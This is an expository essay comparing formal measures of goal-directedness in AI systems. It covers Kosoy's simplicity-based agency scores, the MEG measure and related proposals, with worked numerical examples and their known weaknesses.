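Suppose a robot makes 1,000 left-or-right choices in a maze and reaches the exit in time, and the shortest program for its policy π has length K(π) = 200 bits. The numbers below are invented but consistent with each other. "Uniform" means that every sequence of choices is equally likely, and "simplicity" means that a policy π has probability about 2^(−K(π)).

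| Candidate utility function | K(U) | Chance of doing as well, uniform | Score | Chance of doing as well, simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 whatever happens | 10 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| 1 for making exactly the robot's choices | 210 | 2^(−1,000) | 790 | 2^(−200) | −10 |
| 1 for reaching the exit in time | 50 | 2^(−300) | 250 | 2^(−180) | 130 |
| 1 for failing to reach the exit in time | 55 | 1 | −55 | 1 | −55 |

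The zero reward never scores well, because every policy does equally well under it. The score of the reward for copying the robot depends on ξ. If ξ is uniform, this reward easily scores highest, and a comment under *PreDCA* argues that the same would be true for human brains. The comment counts each additional action as one more symbol in the program for U, although naming one of N actions can take log₂ N bits, which would cancel the gain. But its conclusion holds for any policy with a short program, because the program's length stays fixed as the number of choices grows, while the chance that a random policy matches all of them keeps falling.

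Kosoy and Appel recommend using a simplicity prior over policies for ξ, which solves this problem. A utility function that rewards only the robot's exact choices is about as complex as the policy, and the chance of drawing that policy from ξ is about 2^(−K(π)). The two terms therefore cancel to within a constant, whatever the policy.

With this choice, the score rules out all three rewards in Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs whenever another candidate scores well above zero. If no candidate does, as with a stone, it is sensible to conclude that the system has no particular goal.

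This doesn't refute their theorem, which places no restrictions on the planner. Kosoy's score doesn't require a system to be perfect, but it gives no credit for a goal that the system reliably fails to achieve. This is a reasonable normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it makes the score vulnerable to systematic human mistakes. If adding a bias to the utility function adds 30 bits to its complexity and makes the person's behaviour look 60 bits more successful, the bias will count as a preference.

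Another comment under *PreDCA* describes a similar failure. Suppose one utility function measures happiness by certain chemicals in the brain, and another measures what people would mean by happiness if they were much wiser. The second probably takes more bits to describe, so if an ordinary person's behaviour serves both about equally well, the formula gives the first a higher probability.

### An agency score for the whole policy

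*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, contains a related measure that doesn't draw policies at random. It also lets the system's beliefs vary, by including the reference machine M that defines its Solomonoff prior. The agency of a policy π is

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π under M's prior. K(U, M) is the complexity of the utility function and the machine together. A policy therefore has a high score if some simple combination of goal and beliefs makes it hard for any short program to do as well.

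The copying reward again scores about zero, because K(U) is then about K(π). The same applies to rigged beliefs. A dogmatic prior under which any departure from π probably leads to hell makes π optimal, but the machine M that defines this prior must contain a description of π, which K(U, M) includes.

According to Kosoy, AIXI's g is infinite, and a computable policy scores at most about K(π). She therefore reads g(π) as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. She also states that changing the machine used to measure complexity changes g by at most a constant, whereas no such limit exists for Legg–Hutter intelligence. The constant can still reverse the ranking of two systems with low scores, as it can for the complexities of short strings.

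The invariance also depends on searching over M. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* fixes the prior to make inferring a utility function simpler, and the score then depends on the machine that defines that prior. The post conjectured that if one policy is AIXI's policy for two utility functions, those functions must agree locally up to rescaling and a shift. A later edit marks the conjecture as false in this form, though other versions might be true. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still maintains, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour alone can reveal a utility function, but no theorem yet shows when it does.

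A more basic difficulty is that K ignores running time. Suppose a 5,000-bit program finds the shortest delivery route by trying every possible order of stops, which would take longer than the age of the universe for a hundred stops. A fast route planner with a billion bits of learned weights can't find shorter routes than this program, so its agency score for that goal is at most about 5,000 bits. The score ignores the planner's speed, which is most of what makes it useful. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior with versions that limit computing resources, but has not yet shown which of g's properties would still hold.

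Nobody can compute the scores exactly as defined. In the version with random policies, a longer search can find shorter programs for U, which raises the score, or more policies that do as well as the system, which lowers it. An unfinished calculation therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound. When a reader of *PreDCA* asked how a physical computer could run the protocol, the answer was that the AI would make increasingly informed guesses, using something like logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved. This might work, but it gives no known margin of error for any particular guess.

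### Measures with no complexity term

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a computable measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG applies to Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions and transitions, and to causal models, which specify how variables influence one another.

1. Take a utility function and list every expected utility that some policy can attain.
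2. For each of these values, find the most random policy that attains it.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system does. MEG is the improvement of its predictions over a uniform guess.

For example, suppose a system makes a single choice between four levers, of which only the first pays. The most random policy with a success rate of 70% pulls the first lever with probability 70% and each of the others with probability 10%.

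| What the system does | Best prediction for the first lever | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the first lever | 100% | 2 bits |
| Pulls it 70% of the time | 70% | 0.64 bits |
| Pulls a lever at random | 25% | 0 bits |
| Always pulls the second lever | 0% | 0.42 bits |

The value in the last row is above zero because the system reliably avoids the rewarded lever, which also makes its behavior easier to predict. A user who wants to know whether the system pursues the reward therefore also needs to check whether it gets the reward more often than it would by chance.

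MEG uses random policies in place of simplicity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* justifies this as a form of Occam's razor, since the most random policy with a given expected utility assumes nothing beyond that utility. This excludes the zero reward, because every policy attains the same utility under it, so the only prediction is a uniform guess and MEG is zero. But the copying reward still gets the highest possible score. If the system always pulls the second lever, a reward for pulling the second lever yields the full 2 bits.

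The user has to exclude such rewards by choosing what to test. MacDermott and colleagues offer three options: a known utility function, a class of candidate functions, or a set of variables on which the utility may depend. The last is the least demanding, but if the set includes the system's actions and everything it observes, the candidates include a reward for doing whatever the policy does, and any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Leaving out the actions excludes that reward, but it also excludes any real goal that concerns how the system acts. A user who already suspects a specific goal and has a model of the environment gets an exact answer, which Kosoy's formula cannot provide.

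*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) replaces the complexity term with a choice of two ways to generate policies, one more goal-directed than the other. A policy's score is its probability under the more goal-directed method divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a system can move from any of three rooms to any other, or stay where it is. There are 27 policies, so each has a probability of 1/27 if we choose one uniformly at random. The more goal-directed method draws a random reward for each room and solves for the best policy, which is always to go to the room with the highest reward and stay there. Each of the three policies that do this has a probability of 1/3 and scores 9, while a policy that goes round the rooms in a circle scores 0. The circle could score above 0 if the rewards were for particular moves, because some of those rewards make it optimal.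 The distribution over rewards therefore plays the role that a simplicity prior plays in Kosoy's score, and the user has to choose it.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system, rather than only observing its behaviour, to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. In the grid, an experimenter could move the magenta balloon while the triangle is on its way. A triangle following a memorised route would continue to the old position, while one pursuing the balloon would turn. Kosoy's score already covers changes of this kind, because a full policy specifies the response to every input. Interventions inside the system, such as erasing the stored position of the balloon, would provide evidence that is not in any policy.
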